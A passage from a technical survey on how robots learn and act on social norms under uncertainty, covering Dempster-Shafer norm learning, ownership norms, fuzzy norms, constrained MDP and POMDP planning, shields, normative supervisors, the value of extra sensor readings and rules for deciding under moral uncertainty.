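The width, however, depends only on the number of answers. With p₂ = 0.1, it shrinks by a tenth with each answer, whatever people say. The published results of the later test fit this. A simulated learner ended up with an interval of [0.63, 1.0] for reading in the library, which everyone permitted, and [0.27, 0.64] for talking, which divided people, and both intervals have a width of 0.37. Both papers claim that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement, but this can't be true of the width.

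Sarathy and colleagues used that later test to see what happens when the learner is also unsure where it is. Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom while observing what people did. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the door, and counted what it observed there towards the norms of both rooms.

| Permission | People who agreed | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
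|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

The agents had data from people for ten norms. Agent 1's interval contained the true rate for all ten, and Agent 2's for only four. Agent 2's intervals were also mostly narrower, because it had counted some observations twice. Sarathy and colleagues expected both effects, but the combination is dangerous in a robot. Agent 2 would talk in the library with more confidence than Agent 1 has about anything there, because it couldn't tell the rooms apart. These were single runs, so the exact figures may not mean much.

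Another problem is deciding what counts as evidence for a norm. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a robot could treat a person's quiet behavior in a library as support for a norm of being quiet. But a car that learned from traffic in this way would conclude that speeding is acceptable, because many drivers speed.

### Polite requests

Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, applied the same algorithm to politeness. A waiter should usually hear "Can you get some noodles?" as an order, even though it sounds like a question about ability. They asked 37 people on a college campus what such sentences mean when the hearer is or isn't a waiter, in a restaurant or at a friend's house.

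More specific norms had less evidence. There were 74 sets of answers for each norm that ignored the context, but only 17 to 20 for a norm about one combination of place and role. For "Will you get me some noodles?", the norm that the speaker wants the hearer to fetch noodles had an interval of [0.88, 0.96] in general and a wider one of [0.73, 0.97] if the hearer wasn't a waiter.

Their results also suggest that the order of the answers matters. Two interpretations of the noodles question each had support from 27% of people, but one got the interval [0.19, 0.46] and the other [0.02, 0.29]. One would expect this difference from an algorithm that gives the latest answers the most weight.

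Wen and colleagues then kept only the norms whose interval was centred above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 kept 115 norms and one of 0.81 kept six. This selection ignores the interval's width, which was the reason for using intervals. They left tests on a physical robot to future work.

### Pepper asks three questions

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the norm format on a real humanoid robot, Pepper. They drove it to ten places on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each one, Pepper guessed the type of room from its camera, and an experimenter typed in the correct label. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there, such as talk loudly or walk around.

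Pepper guessed correctly in four of the five rooms of a new type and four of the five of a familiar type. The two errors did not affect the norms because the experimenter supplied the right label before the questions began. The experimenter also typed the answers, based on the earlier studies. The experiment therefore shows that the method runs on a robot, but not what the robot would learn from the people in those rooms.

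A single answer made a norm completely certain, with an interval of [0, 0] or [1, 1]. This gives up the main advantage of Dempster-Shafer theory, since one person's answer should leave much of the mass undecided. When the experimenter said no to quiet talking in the first library and yes in the second, the interval became [0, 0.5]. Other norms ended with [0.5, 1], presumably after a yes and then a no. If so, the order of the same two answers determines whether the interval lies below or above 0.5.

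Ayub and Wagner left choosing actions on the basis of these norms to future work.

### Who owns the wallet?

A robot that tidies a room should throw away an empty can but not somebody's photograph. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that has to learn such norms when ownership is uncertain. It stores the probability that each person owns each object and applies rules such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns" to these probabilities, much as a probabilistic logic program would. If a wallet belongs to Alexis with probability 0.75, throwing it away is forbidden with probability 0.75. The robot obeys the prohibition if this probability is above a threshold that the user has set.

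The robot learns rules from direct instructions and from examples ("don't throw this away"). It can also use a rule to infer facts. Suppose a mug belongs to Alexis with probability 0.3 and, independently, to Blake with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one of them owns it is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If a person stops the robot from throwing the mug away, and ownership is the only possible reason, the probability that it belongs to Alexis rises to 0.3 / 0.51 ≈ 0.59.

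But the reprimand could also mean that the robot has the wrong rules. Perhaps nobody owns the mug and there is a rule about mugs. Ideally, the robot would update its probabilities for the rules and the owners together. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to assign prior probabilities to the rules, so they used a cut-off. The robot learns new rules if its current ones contradict more than 10% of what people have told it. Otherwise, it updates its probabilities for the owners.

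In simulations with 20 blocks and three people, the learned rules correctly predicted 99.5% of permissions when the robot had examples for every block and knew the owners. This fell to 88.9% when it was only 40 to 80% sure of the owners, and to 76.1% when it also had examples for only a quarter of the blocks. Assuming everything was allowed would have been correct for 58.3% of permissions. With noisy or scarce data, the learned rules often differed considerably from the real ones, even where their predictions were right.

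Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Baxter refused a second user's order to throw away an object it believed belonged to the first user, but obeyed once the second user claimed to be the sole owner. A robot that accepts such claims also needs a way to judge when they might be false.

### Vague norms

Some norms remain unclear even when everybody agrees on them and the robot measures everything perfectly. "Keep an adequate distance" doesn't specify a number of metres. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) handles this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A distance of 2 metres might be "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. These degrees describe how well each word fits the measured distance, not the probability that the distance is low or medium.

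SONAR's rules then link such words. A low distance suggests a personal situation, which calls for a low voice. To adapt to a particular society, the software shifts the meaning of "medium distance" towards the average of the distances it has observed there, and widens or narrows it to match their spread.

In a study, 25 adults talked to a small Nao robot running SONAR and to the same robot running as a plain chatbot. They found the SONAR version more positive and enjoyable, and trusted it more. But it also started topics on its own and followed people's gaze, so the study can't separate the effect of the norms from the effect of this livelier behavior. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad switched off the adaptation for these conversations because one session provides too little data, and tested it in simulation instead.

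Fuzzy degrees don't replace probabilities. A robot whose sensor can't distinguish 1 metre from 3 needs a probability for each distance as well as a fuzzy degree for each word. SONAR sometimes applies a threshold to uncertain readings, recording a belief about a person's emotion only if more than half of at least 30 readings agree.

### Belief functions in logic programs

Azzolini and colleagues add Dempster-Shafer intervals to the kind of program that computes the probability of compliance. Their main motivation is visual recognition with labels at several levels of generality. If a detector gives 0.5 to "cyclist", 0.3 to the broader label "two-wheeler" and 0.2 to "empty lane", the 0.3 may or may not concern a cyclist, so the interval for a norm about cyclists is [0.5, 0.8]. A drone that has found no red block under its path, but leaves a mass of 0.2 undecided for blocks it may have missed,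 would comply with a probability between 0.8 and 1.

Azzolini and colleagues have not implemented the system, and there is a gap in the theory that an implementation would rest on. One of their proofs assumes that the belief in a statement and the belief in its negation add up to 1. In their own urn, the belief in "blue" is 0.1 and the belief in "not blue" is 0.3. The error affects the results. One of their examples asks whether a ball from this urn is blue or a ball from a second urn is orange, where exactly 30% of the second urn is orange. They list three cases (only the first, only the second, both) and get [0.19, 0.97]. Splitting the same question into "the second ball is orange" and "the second isn't orange but the first is blue" gives

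0.3 + 0.7 × [0.1, 0.7] = [0.37, 0.79]

An answer that depends on how the program happens to divide up the cases isn't yet safe to use for checking norms.

### An uncertain scene and an uncertain norm together

The simplest way to combine the two is to average the norms of the possible places. A robot with Agent 1's intervals that is 70% sure it is in the library, and otherwise in the boardroom, would get

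0.7 × [0.27, 0.64] + 0.3 × [0.62, 1.0] ≈ [0.38, 0.75]

for permission to talk. The calculation is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. If the robot asked a million people about the library, the interval would shrink to about 0.42, and the robot would know exactly what people think, which is that they disagree. A 42% share of opinion is not a 42% chance that a norm exists. The average also hides what the robot should do next, since a sign on the door would settle which room it is in but not what people there expect.

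It is better to keep uncertainty about the norm separate from uncertainty about the facts until the decision. Suppose the space to the car's right is a cycle lane, and the car has learned that local drivers expect it to pull in there for an ambulance with a probability somewhere in [0.6, 0.9]. With the original weights, staying has an expected loss between 0.6 and 0.9, and moving right has an expected loss of 2p, where p is the probability that a cyclist is there. After an alarm, the expected loss from moving is 1.33, so the car should stay wherever the true probability lies in the interval. After a clear reading it is 0.02, so the car should move. The uncertainty about the norm affects the choice only if p is between 0.3 and 0.45. A car that used the centre of the interval, 0.75, would switch from moving to staying at p = 0.375, with no indication that the better choice depended on where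 in the interval the true probability lay.

No robot in the published experiments described here chose its actions using a measure of doubt about both the scene and the norm. Agent 2 was unsure of both, but it only learned and never acted. Tan and colleagues came closest. They ordered a simulated robot to throw away all 20 blocks except where a norm forbade it. The robot started without knowing the norms or who owned the blocks, and made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. But the system keeps no measure of doubt about its rules, so a rule it inferred from a few examples counts as much, once adopted, as one a person stated outright.

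## Planning under norms, and looking again before acting

A car that detects a possible cyclist on its right can look again, or creep forward to where its camera has a better view, before it decides to move over or stay put. Whether the extra look is worth the delay depends on what the car might do afterwards, so it has to compare whole plans rather than single actions.

### Decision processes

The standard model for such comparisons is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts:

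- a set of states, such as "cyclist on the right, ambulance behind"
- a set of actions
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′
- a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s (or a reward, which is a negative cost)

A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy minimises the expected total cost, and its value in each state satisfies

V(s) = min_a [C(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)]

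where the sum is over all next states s′. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less.

An MDP includes uncertainty about what will happen next, but the robot always knows which state it is in now. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops this assumption. It adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, such as the 0.90 chance of an alarm when a cyclist is there. The robot then plans over belief states:

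V(b) = min_a [C(b, a) + γ × Σ P(z | b, a) × V(b_z)]

The sum is over the possible observations z. The term C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a, and b_z is the belief state that Bayes' rule gives after observing z.

This makes planning much harder, because there are infinitely many belief states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding the best policy is undecidable in general, even for a robot with a complete model of its environment. In practice, robots use approximations.

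But only the second model gives a robot a reason to look. In an MDP, the robot already knows whether there is a cyclist, so an action that only provides information wastes time.

A POMDP can hide ethical principles as well as physical facts. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Abel and colleagues proposed in 2016 to hide the utility function that represents the correct ethical principle, so that the robot has to learn it.

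### A cost, a constraint or a limit on risk

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine and must not enter a zone that is closed for cleaning. It doesn't know exactly which corridors are closed today, and it has three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Probability of entering a closed zone |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.02 |
| Long | 10 | 0 |

A designer can assign a penalty to a violation. If entering a closed zone is as bad as a delay of W minutes, the short route is best when W is below about 11, the medium route from there up to 350, and the long route above that. With a hard constraint, the robot rejects every plan that might break the norm, so it takes the long route however urgent the medicine is. With a limit of 0.05 on the probability of a violation, it rejects only the short route and takes the medium one.

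If the limit applies to the policy as a whole, the robot could choose its route at random, taking the short route on average once in six trips and the medium route otherwise. The overall probability of a violation would then be exactly 0.05, and the average trip would take 2.67 minutes instead of 3. This is the best policy under the limit, but whenever the robot takes the short route, it runs a risk four times as high as the limit. Applying the limit to each trip separately would prevent this.

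In Waldner and colleagues' tests on a simulated robot arm, an agent that penalized predicted violations was less law-abiding than one that ruled them out, but it reached its goal in 95.8% of runs, compared with 66.2%. Part of the difference in success rates comes from the red sign, which stopped the stricter agent after it had broken the law.

Discounting causes a different problem, because it lets a robot make a violation count for less by postponing it. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps from now counts for only 37% of an immediate one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) avoids this by constraining the undiscounted probability of reaching a state. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, maximise the usefulness of a robot's mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, subject to a constraint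 in deontic logic. Their method finds a local maximum, so a very different policy may obey the constraint and do better. It also works on MDPs, so it assumes that the robot sees the true state.

### Norms about time

Many norms concern a sequence of states rather than a single one. Linear temporal logic can express them by adding a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". With steps of one second, some typical norms are:

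- Never be in the closed zone: G ¬z
- Don't talk to a person until she has finished speaking: G (¬talk U ¬speaking)
- Move right within five seconds of an emergency vehicle approaching: G (e → r ∨ X r ∨ XX r ∨ …), with up to five Xs in a row

The second formula uses "until", which in standard temporal logic also requires the awaited event to happen eventually. If the person never stopped speaking, the robot would break the norm even if it stayed quiet.

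Real norms often have deadlines. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) uses them in a disaster scenario, where a norm has a condition that activates it and a time by which the agent must comply.

A robot needs memory to plan with such norms, because the present state of the road doesn't show whether a car is still within the five seconds. Software therefore translates each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that changes state at each step. For the deadline, the automaton counts the seconds since the siren came close. The planner combines the states of the road and the automaton into one larger state, and can then use ordinary MDP methods to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

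### Choosing the least serious violation

This approach fails when the norms can't all be satisfied. Every policy then has zero probability of satisfying them all, so the planner has no basis for choosing one policy over another.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, solve this by allowing the robot to suspend norms. At each step it chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and costs the norm's weight w. The total is

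violation cost = Σ_t γ^t × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

and the robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost. It may suspend a minor norm for a moment in order to keep a major one.

They tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't get damaged (200), don't let humans be injured (40,000) and don't interrupt people who are talking (5). The discount factor was 0.99.

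| Situation | What the robot did | Violation cost | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage it | Waited three steps for it to dry | 2.97 | 200 for vacuuming it |
| Broken glass, no way to warn the human | Vacuumed the glass and was damaged | 200 | At least 5,001 for leaving it |
| Broken glass, human on the phone | Interrupted the call, then left the glass | 103.96 | 200 for vacuuming it |

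The figure of 5,001 is the sum of 1 for one step with a dirty room and 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,000 for the chance that the human walks into the glass. In the last case, the robot arrives one step later, when the human is still on the phone with probability 0.8, so the interruption adds 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 = 3.96. The other 100 is for leaving the room dirty forever, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

That sum depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the total penalty for a permanently dirty room would be 200, and the robot would vacuum the glass after all. The discount factor, which mainly serves to keep the sums finite, therefore determines whether the robot sacrifices itself or leaves broken glass on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

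The method becomes slow as norms are added, because the number of ways to keep or suspend them at each step grows from 16 with four norms to more than a million with 20. It also assumes that the robot sees the true state and knows how likely each outcome of its actions is. The robot in the example knows that the thing on the floor is glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave partial observability to future work.

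### Keeping the task separate from the ethics

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to expressing both the task and the norms as weights, because the robot may then trade one against the other in ways nobody intended. They keep the two apart:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

V(π) measures how well policy π does the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy is morally acceptable. They offer three versions of ρ, each a simplified form of a theory in moral philosophy:

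- For divine command theory, the policy must have zero probability of entering a forbidden state.
- For prima facie duties, each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- For virtue ethics, the policy may only do what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

The first is a hard constraint, and the second limits an expected cost. The third is a different kind of rule, and it leaves the robot with no permitted action in a state that no exemplar encountered.

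They also define the "price of morality" as the largest loss in value, over all states, compared with a policy that ignores ethics. For a simulated car on three journeys, the price was 15 to 20% under a ban on speeding, and 21 to 28% if the car also had to slow down among many pedestrians. Tolerating some neglect of duties reduced the price to between 7 and 24%, depending on the journey and on how much neglect the designer allowed. Imitating drivers who avoid highways and places with many students raised it to as much as 94% on one journey. A designer can use these figures to see how much value would be lost under a norm before adopting it.

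With the tolerance, the car sometimes chose its speed on the first road at random. The hospital robot's limit has the same side effect.

In a small study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make a car follow a set of moral requirements. When they defined the duties and the tolerance separately, all of their policies met the requirements, and the work took 24 minutes on average. When they changed the car's reward function instead, most policies either failed to meet the requirements or did the task inefficiently, and the work took 45 minutes.

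The planner is an MDP and assumes full observability, so as soon as the car turns onto a road, it observes without error whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy. Suppose that traffic is heavy on 20% of roads, as in the simulation, and that a real camera misclassifies heavy traffic as light 10% of the time. The car would then drive too fast among pedestrians on 2% of roads, although the probability of this is zero in the planner's model. If the designer added the camera's errors to the model, the zero-probability rule would make the car drive slowly on every road. Svegliato and colleagues mention that a developer could use a POMDP instead, but they don't test one.

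### Supervisors for robots that learn

A robot that learns by trial and error may not have a model it can plan with. For such robots, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and two colleagues introduced the normative supervisor in 2021, a separate program that checks each action against a set of norms. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it works:

1. A labelling function translates the current state into a list of true atoms.
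2. The supervisor adds the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover derives what is obligatory and forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that don't comply, and the robot picks the best of the rest.
4. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each by how much of the normative system it violates and allows only those with the lowest score.

Neufeld argues that temporal logic suits simple safety constraints better than legal norms, which have exceptions and definitions. For example, a car must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a program needs a definition that counts turning right as proceeding, and perhaps one that counts coming within a metre of another object as unsafe. Defeasible deontic logic can represent both the exception and the definitions directly.

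A robot that filters one action at a time may choose an action that complies now but leads to a state where every option is a violation. Svegliato and colleagues make this criticism of Arkin's ethical governor. Neufeld's 2022 version instead uses the supervisor during training. The robot receives a punishment whenever the prover shows that the chosen action is forbidden, and it learns to predict future punishments separately from its ordinary rewards. It can then avoid situations that lead to violations later. In tests on a simplified Pac-Man game, where the norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and not eat ghosts, the method worked whatever the size of the punishment.

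A related idea is the restraining bolt, named after a device fitted to droids in Star Wars. It is a module outside the learning program that follows the robot's behaviour over time and adds its own rewards or penalties. Waldner and colleagues report that Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan built a version in 2024 that uses deontic logic to generate penalties for violating norms.

Both methods need atoms that are definitely true or false. The labelling function has to list which atoms are true in the current state, which is easy in Pac-Man because the game supplies the ghosts' positions. A restraining bolt may have its own sensors, but if they are wrong, it will penalise the wrong behaviour. For example, if it mistook shadows for cyclists and penalised the robot for hitting them, the robot would learn to avoid shadows.

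### Norms that change

People also change their minds about what a robot may do. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions, and later that it must share her health conditions with her children.

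Their program stores every statement with the time it was made and works out Karli's current wishes when it needs them. A later permission makes an exception to a broader earlier prohibition. A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission allows. If a prohibition covers only part of what a permission allows, it applies to that part regardless of which came first. The designer chooses a default for cases where Karli has said nothing. "Forbidden" suits sharing private information, and "permitted" suits something like sitting down.

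The planner then treats "Karli believes this is permissible" as a precondition of the plan. The program always gave the right answer in 1,536 artificial dialogues about sharing people's preferences, which covered every type of conflict in the theory. This is good evidence that the software implements the theory correctly, but it doesn't show how well the theory fits what real people mean.

The program uses no probabilities, since it either proves a fact or doesn't. The test input also included the speaker's identity, which a robot in a kitchen would have to work out from a voice or a face. A default of "forbidden" doesn't fully protect Karli. Suppose she has said "you may share my records" and "don't share them with my ex-husband". If the program can't prove that the man asking is her ex-husband, it applies the permission instead of the prohibition and gives him the records.

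### Shields for robots that can't see everything

Carr and colleagues use a shield for robots that may not see the true state. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states with a probability above zero. The designer specifies which states the robot must avoid and which it must eventually reach. A belief support is "winning" if some policy is certain to avoid the forbidden states and reaches the target states with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could result from it is also winning.

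For this, the robot only needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, not their exact probabilities. If the model is right about what is possible, a shielded robot never enters a forbidden state, even while it is learning. It will also eventually reach its goal if it keeps trying all the allowed actions, but there is no guarantee of how long this takes. If the designer only wants the robot to avoid certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality, but it must not omit any that do.

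In tests on six simulated grid worlds, a robot without a shield broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and a shielded robot never did. Some designers may want to remove the shield after training, for instance because it is too cautious. When Carr and colleagues switched it off suddenly, there were 1,867 violations during training, compared with 27 when they phased it out gradually.

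The shield sometimes leads a robot to look again before acting, even though no one programmed it to. In one test, a robot had to escape a faster pursuer. It could see the pursuer only at close range, but it could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point, the shield blocked two directions because the pursuer might be there. The robot then scanned the grid, which narrowed down where the pursuer could be.

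This works when a sensor reliably rules things out within its limited range, but not for the car, whose detector misses one cyclist in ten. A cyclist remains in the belief support no matter how many clear readings the car takes, so a shield that protected her would never let the car move right. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) continues this line of work by composing shields from parts.

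### What another look is worth

With probabilities, the car can calculate how much a look would help. This example uses the original weights, 2 for endangering a cyclist and 1 for failing to yield. Before the car has any reading, the probability of a cyclist is 0.10, so moving right has an expected violation of 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, while staying has an expected violation of 1. If the car has to act now, it should move right.

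Suppose it takes one reading first. With probability 0.135 there is an alarm. The probability of a cyclist rises to 0.667, moving right would cost 1.33, and the car stays at a cost of 1. With probability 0.865 there is no alarm. The probability of a cyclist falls to 0.0116, and the car moves right at a cost of 0.023. The expected violation is therefore

0.135 × 1 + 0.865 × 0.023 ≈ 0.155

The reading lowers it from 0.20 to 0.155, so its value is 0.045. If the cyclist norm has a weight of 20 instead, a car that has to act now should stay, at a cost of 1. With a reading, it stays after an alarm and moves right otherwise:

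0.135 × 1 + 0.865 × 0.231 ≈ 0.335

The value of the reading is now 0.665, about fifteen times what it was before. The next table adds a weight of 100 and a second reading whose errors are independent of those in the first.

| Weight of the cyclist norm | Act now | One reading | Two readings | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.335 | 0.207 | 0.10 |
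| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.287 | 0.10 |

(Even a perfect sensor leaves 0.10, because the car fails to yield whenever a cyclist really is there.)

If looking prevents more expected violation than it adds, the plan with the lowest expected violation begins with a look, and a car that moves or stays put without looking does worse by its own norms. In this sense, a duty to look follows from the duties to yield and to protect cyclists, even though none of the norms is about looking.

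A reading has value only if it could change what the car does. On the road where cyclists are present in 1% of cases, the probability that a cyclist is there after an alarm is 0.15. With a weight of 2, moving right then has an expected penalty of 0.31, so the car would move anyway and the reading has no value. With a weight of 100 on the original road, a single reading also has no value, because the car would stay in its lane even if the reading were clear. Two readings together have a value of 0.71. A program that considered only one reading at a time would never take the first, so the car has to plan the whole sequence.

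The second reading helps only if it doesn't share the errors of the first, so the car should use its radar or change its position rather than rely on the next camera frame. It must also take the earlier readings into account. If errors are independent, a detector facing a real cyclist will report an empty lane at least once in ten readings with probability 0.65, so a car that kept checking until the lane appeared empty, and then relied only on the last reading, would often hit her.

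A clear reading also goes out of date. With a weight of 80, moving right immediately after a clear reading has an expected cost of 0.92, so the car may do it. A second later, the expected cost is 1.63 because a cyclist may have arrived, so the car should stay.

Several of the other ways of handling uncertainty give the car no reason to look. If the car judges actions by their worst case under the original norms, staying has a worst case of 1. Looking first with a perfect sensor leaves the worst case at 1, because the sensor might detect a cyclist. Under norms that refer only to the car's beliefs, as in Engesser and Ciabattoni's rewritten version, a car that can't rule out a cyclist breaks no norm by staying, so it gains nothing by looking. A designer who uses such norms has to add a separate duty to look.

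### When waiting breaks a norm too

Stopping can be the more harmful choice when a robot is unsure, though engineers often treat it as the safe one. In the original example, the car's expected violation is 1 if it stays, five times that of moving right. A delivery robot that stops in a doorway during a fire alarm blocks the exit, and a care robot that waits for certainty before calling an ambulance may call too late.

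A planner that contains only prohibitions can't represent that a robot is sometimes supposed to act, because doing nothing usually satisfies all of them. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) note in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that prohibitions rule actions out without indicating what to do instead. In their experiments, people shown pictures of everyday places named more things that one is supposed to do there than things that are forbidden, and recognised the first kind faster. People are therefore likely to notice when a robot fails to do what the situation calls for.

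Olson and colleagues' program has this gap by design. When Karli says that it *must* share her health conditions with her children, the program treats sharing only as permissible. If it refuses to answer a child, it breaks her instruction, but its planner cannot detect that.

Some robots ask a person when several options remain, but this also takes time. Suppose that the cyclist norm has a weight of 20, that each second of delay to the ambulance adds a penalty of 0.05, and that a remote operator misjudges the lane 2% of the time. Taking a reading takes one second, for a total penalty of 0.335 + 0.05 = 0.385. Asking the operator carries a penalty of 0.156 for the remaining risk of a violation, plus 0.05 for each second until the answer arrives. Asking is better than taking a reading only if the operator answers within about four and a half seconds. If a norm sets a limit of five seconds and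 the operator needs ten, handing over the decision is certain to break that norm.

Looking and asking can also break norms. A care robot that opens a bathroom door to check whether a patient has fallen intrudes on her privacy, and sending the video to a remote operator intrudes further. The robot has to take these violations into account when it decides whether and how to check. If it has already heard a cry, opening the door may still be right, but it could perhaps knock and call her name first.

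The car can avoid some of these conflicts by acting earlier. If it starts checking its right-hand side when it first hears the siren, it has time for two independent readings before the ambulance is close enough that the car must yield. With a weight of 100, checking early reduces the expected violation from 1 to 0.287 and delays nobody.

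## Deciding when both the facts and the morality are uncertain

The car's best plan depends on the weight of the cyclist norm, and a designer who is unsure of that weight faces moral uncertainty as well as sensor uncertainty. Suppose she gives 0.7 credence to a lenient view that endangering a cyclist is twice as bad as failing to yield, and 0.3 to a strict view that it is 20 times as bad.

### Four rules and their thresholds

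The best-known rule, which MacAskill and colleagues defend, treats credences like probabilities. Each view gives every act a value, called its choiceworthiness (CW), and the agent maximises the credence-weighted average. When the facts are uncertain too, the formula averages over the possible states s as well as the views i:

EC(a) = Σ_i C_i × Σ_s P(s) × CW_i(a, s)

If p is the probability of a cyclist, moving right has an expected cost of

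p × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20) = 7.4 × p

and staying costs 1 on either view. The car should therefore stay if p is above 1/7.4 ≈ 0.135. On the lenient view alone the threshold is 0.5, as before, and on the strict one it is 0.05.

A second rule is to follow the most likely view, which leaves the threshold at 0.5. A third is to rank the views and use the lower-ranked one only to break ties. If the strict view ranks first, the threshold is 0.05. A fourth is to take a vote among the views. With a separate vote on each decision, weighted by credence, the lenient view wins every disagreement by 0.7 to 0.3, so the threshold is again 0.5.

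The choice of rule matters only when p is between 0.05 and 0.5, because the views agree outside that range. On the quiet road, where cyclists are present in 1% of cases, an alarm raises p to 0.154. Moving right then has an expected cost of 0.31 on the lenient view, 3.08 on the strict view and 1.14 when the views are averaged. A car that averages the views therefore stays in its lane, while one that follows the most likely view moves right.

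Following the most likely view has the same flaw as doing whatever is most likely to be objectively right, since it ignores how much is at stake on the other views. Its result also depends on how the designer counts views. If she splits the lenient view into three versions with weights of 1.9, 2 and 2.1, each with a credence of about 0.23, the strict view becomes the most likely. The threshold then drops from 0.5 to 0.05, even though the average weight is still 7.4.

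Taking a sensor reading can make the moral question irrelevant. On the ordinary road, before any reading, p is 0.10 and the best action depends on which moral view is correct. A car that averages the two views would move right, at an expected cost of 0.74. If it could learn which view is correct, the expected cost would fall to 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. A single reading would instead reduce it to 0.21, and the same action would then be best under both views (staying after an alarm, moving after a clear reading). So here the car should take a reading before trying to find out which view is correct.

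Some philosophers reject all such rules. They hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral view is correct, not on how confident they are in each view. This may be true of the objective "ought", but a designer who doesn't know which view is correct can't apply it, just as Jackson's doctor can't follow the advice "prescribe the cure" without knowing which drug is the cure.

### Views that share no unit

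The figure of 7.4 assumes that failing to yield is equally bad on both views. Neither view implies this, since each fixes only a ratio, 2 to 1 or 20 to 1. Suppose instead that endangering a cyclist is equally bad on both views, with a badness of 20. Failing to yield then has a badness of 10 on the lenient view and 1 on the strict view, which averages to 7.3, and the threshold is 7.3/20 = 0.365. The views and credences are the same, but the car on the quiet road now moves to the right after an alarm.

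The problem is worse for views that only rank options and have no numbers at all. Kyle Bogosian, who argued in 2017 that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, proposed a procedure that includes such views. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, describe its four steps:

1. Merge all views that share a unit into one, by taking their credence-weighted average.
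2. For a view that only ranks options, score each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it (a Borda score).
3. Divide each view's scores by their standard deviation, so that no view gains influence through its choice of unit.
4. Multiply by the credences, add up, and choose the option with the highest total.

For example, in the version of the traffic case where the car can also slow down and edge over, p = 0.667 after an alarm. Suppose the lenient view has a credence of 0.7, and a rule-based view with a credence of 0.3 ranks holding position first, edging over second and moving fully right last.

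| | Lenient view | Divided by 0.51 | Rule-based view | Divided by 1.63 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move fully right | −1.33 | −2.64 | −2 | −1.22 | −2.21 |
| Hold position | −0.33 | −0.66 | +2 | +1.22 | −0.09 |
| Edge over | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |

The car holds its position. This seems a fair compromise, because the lenient view only slightly favours edging over.

Now suppose a parked van makes it impossible to move fully right. Losing this option reverses the decision, which it shouldn't, because the option was the worst on both views. The standard deviations are now 0.067 and 1, and after normalisation the two remaining options differ by 2 on each view. Edging over wins by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Bogosian wanted to calculate the standard deviation over a representative set of actions instead of the options at hand, which would make such reversals rarer.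 Takeshita and colleagues found such a set too difficult to choose and used the options at hand.

Such reversals are hard to rule out entirely. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that if a deterministic voting rule always respects unanimous preferences and never lets an irrelevant option change the result, a single voter decides everything.

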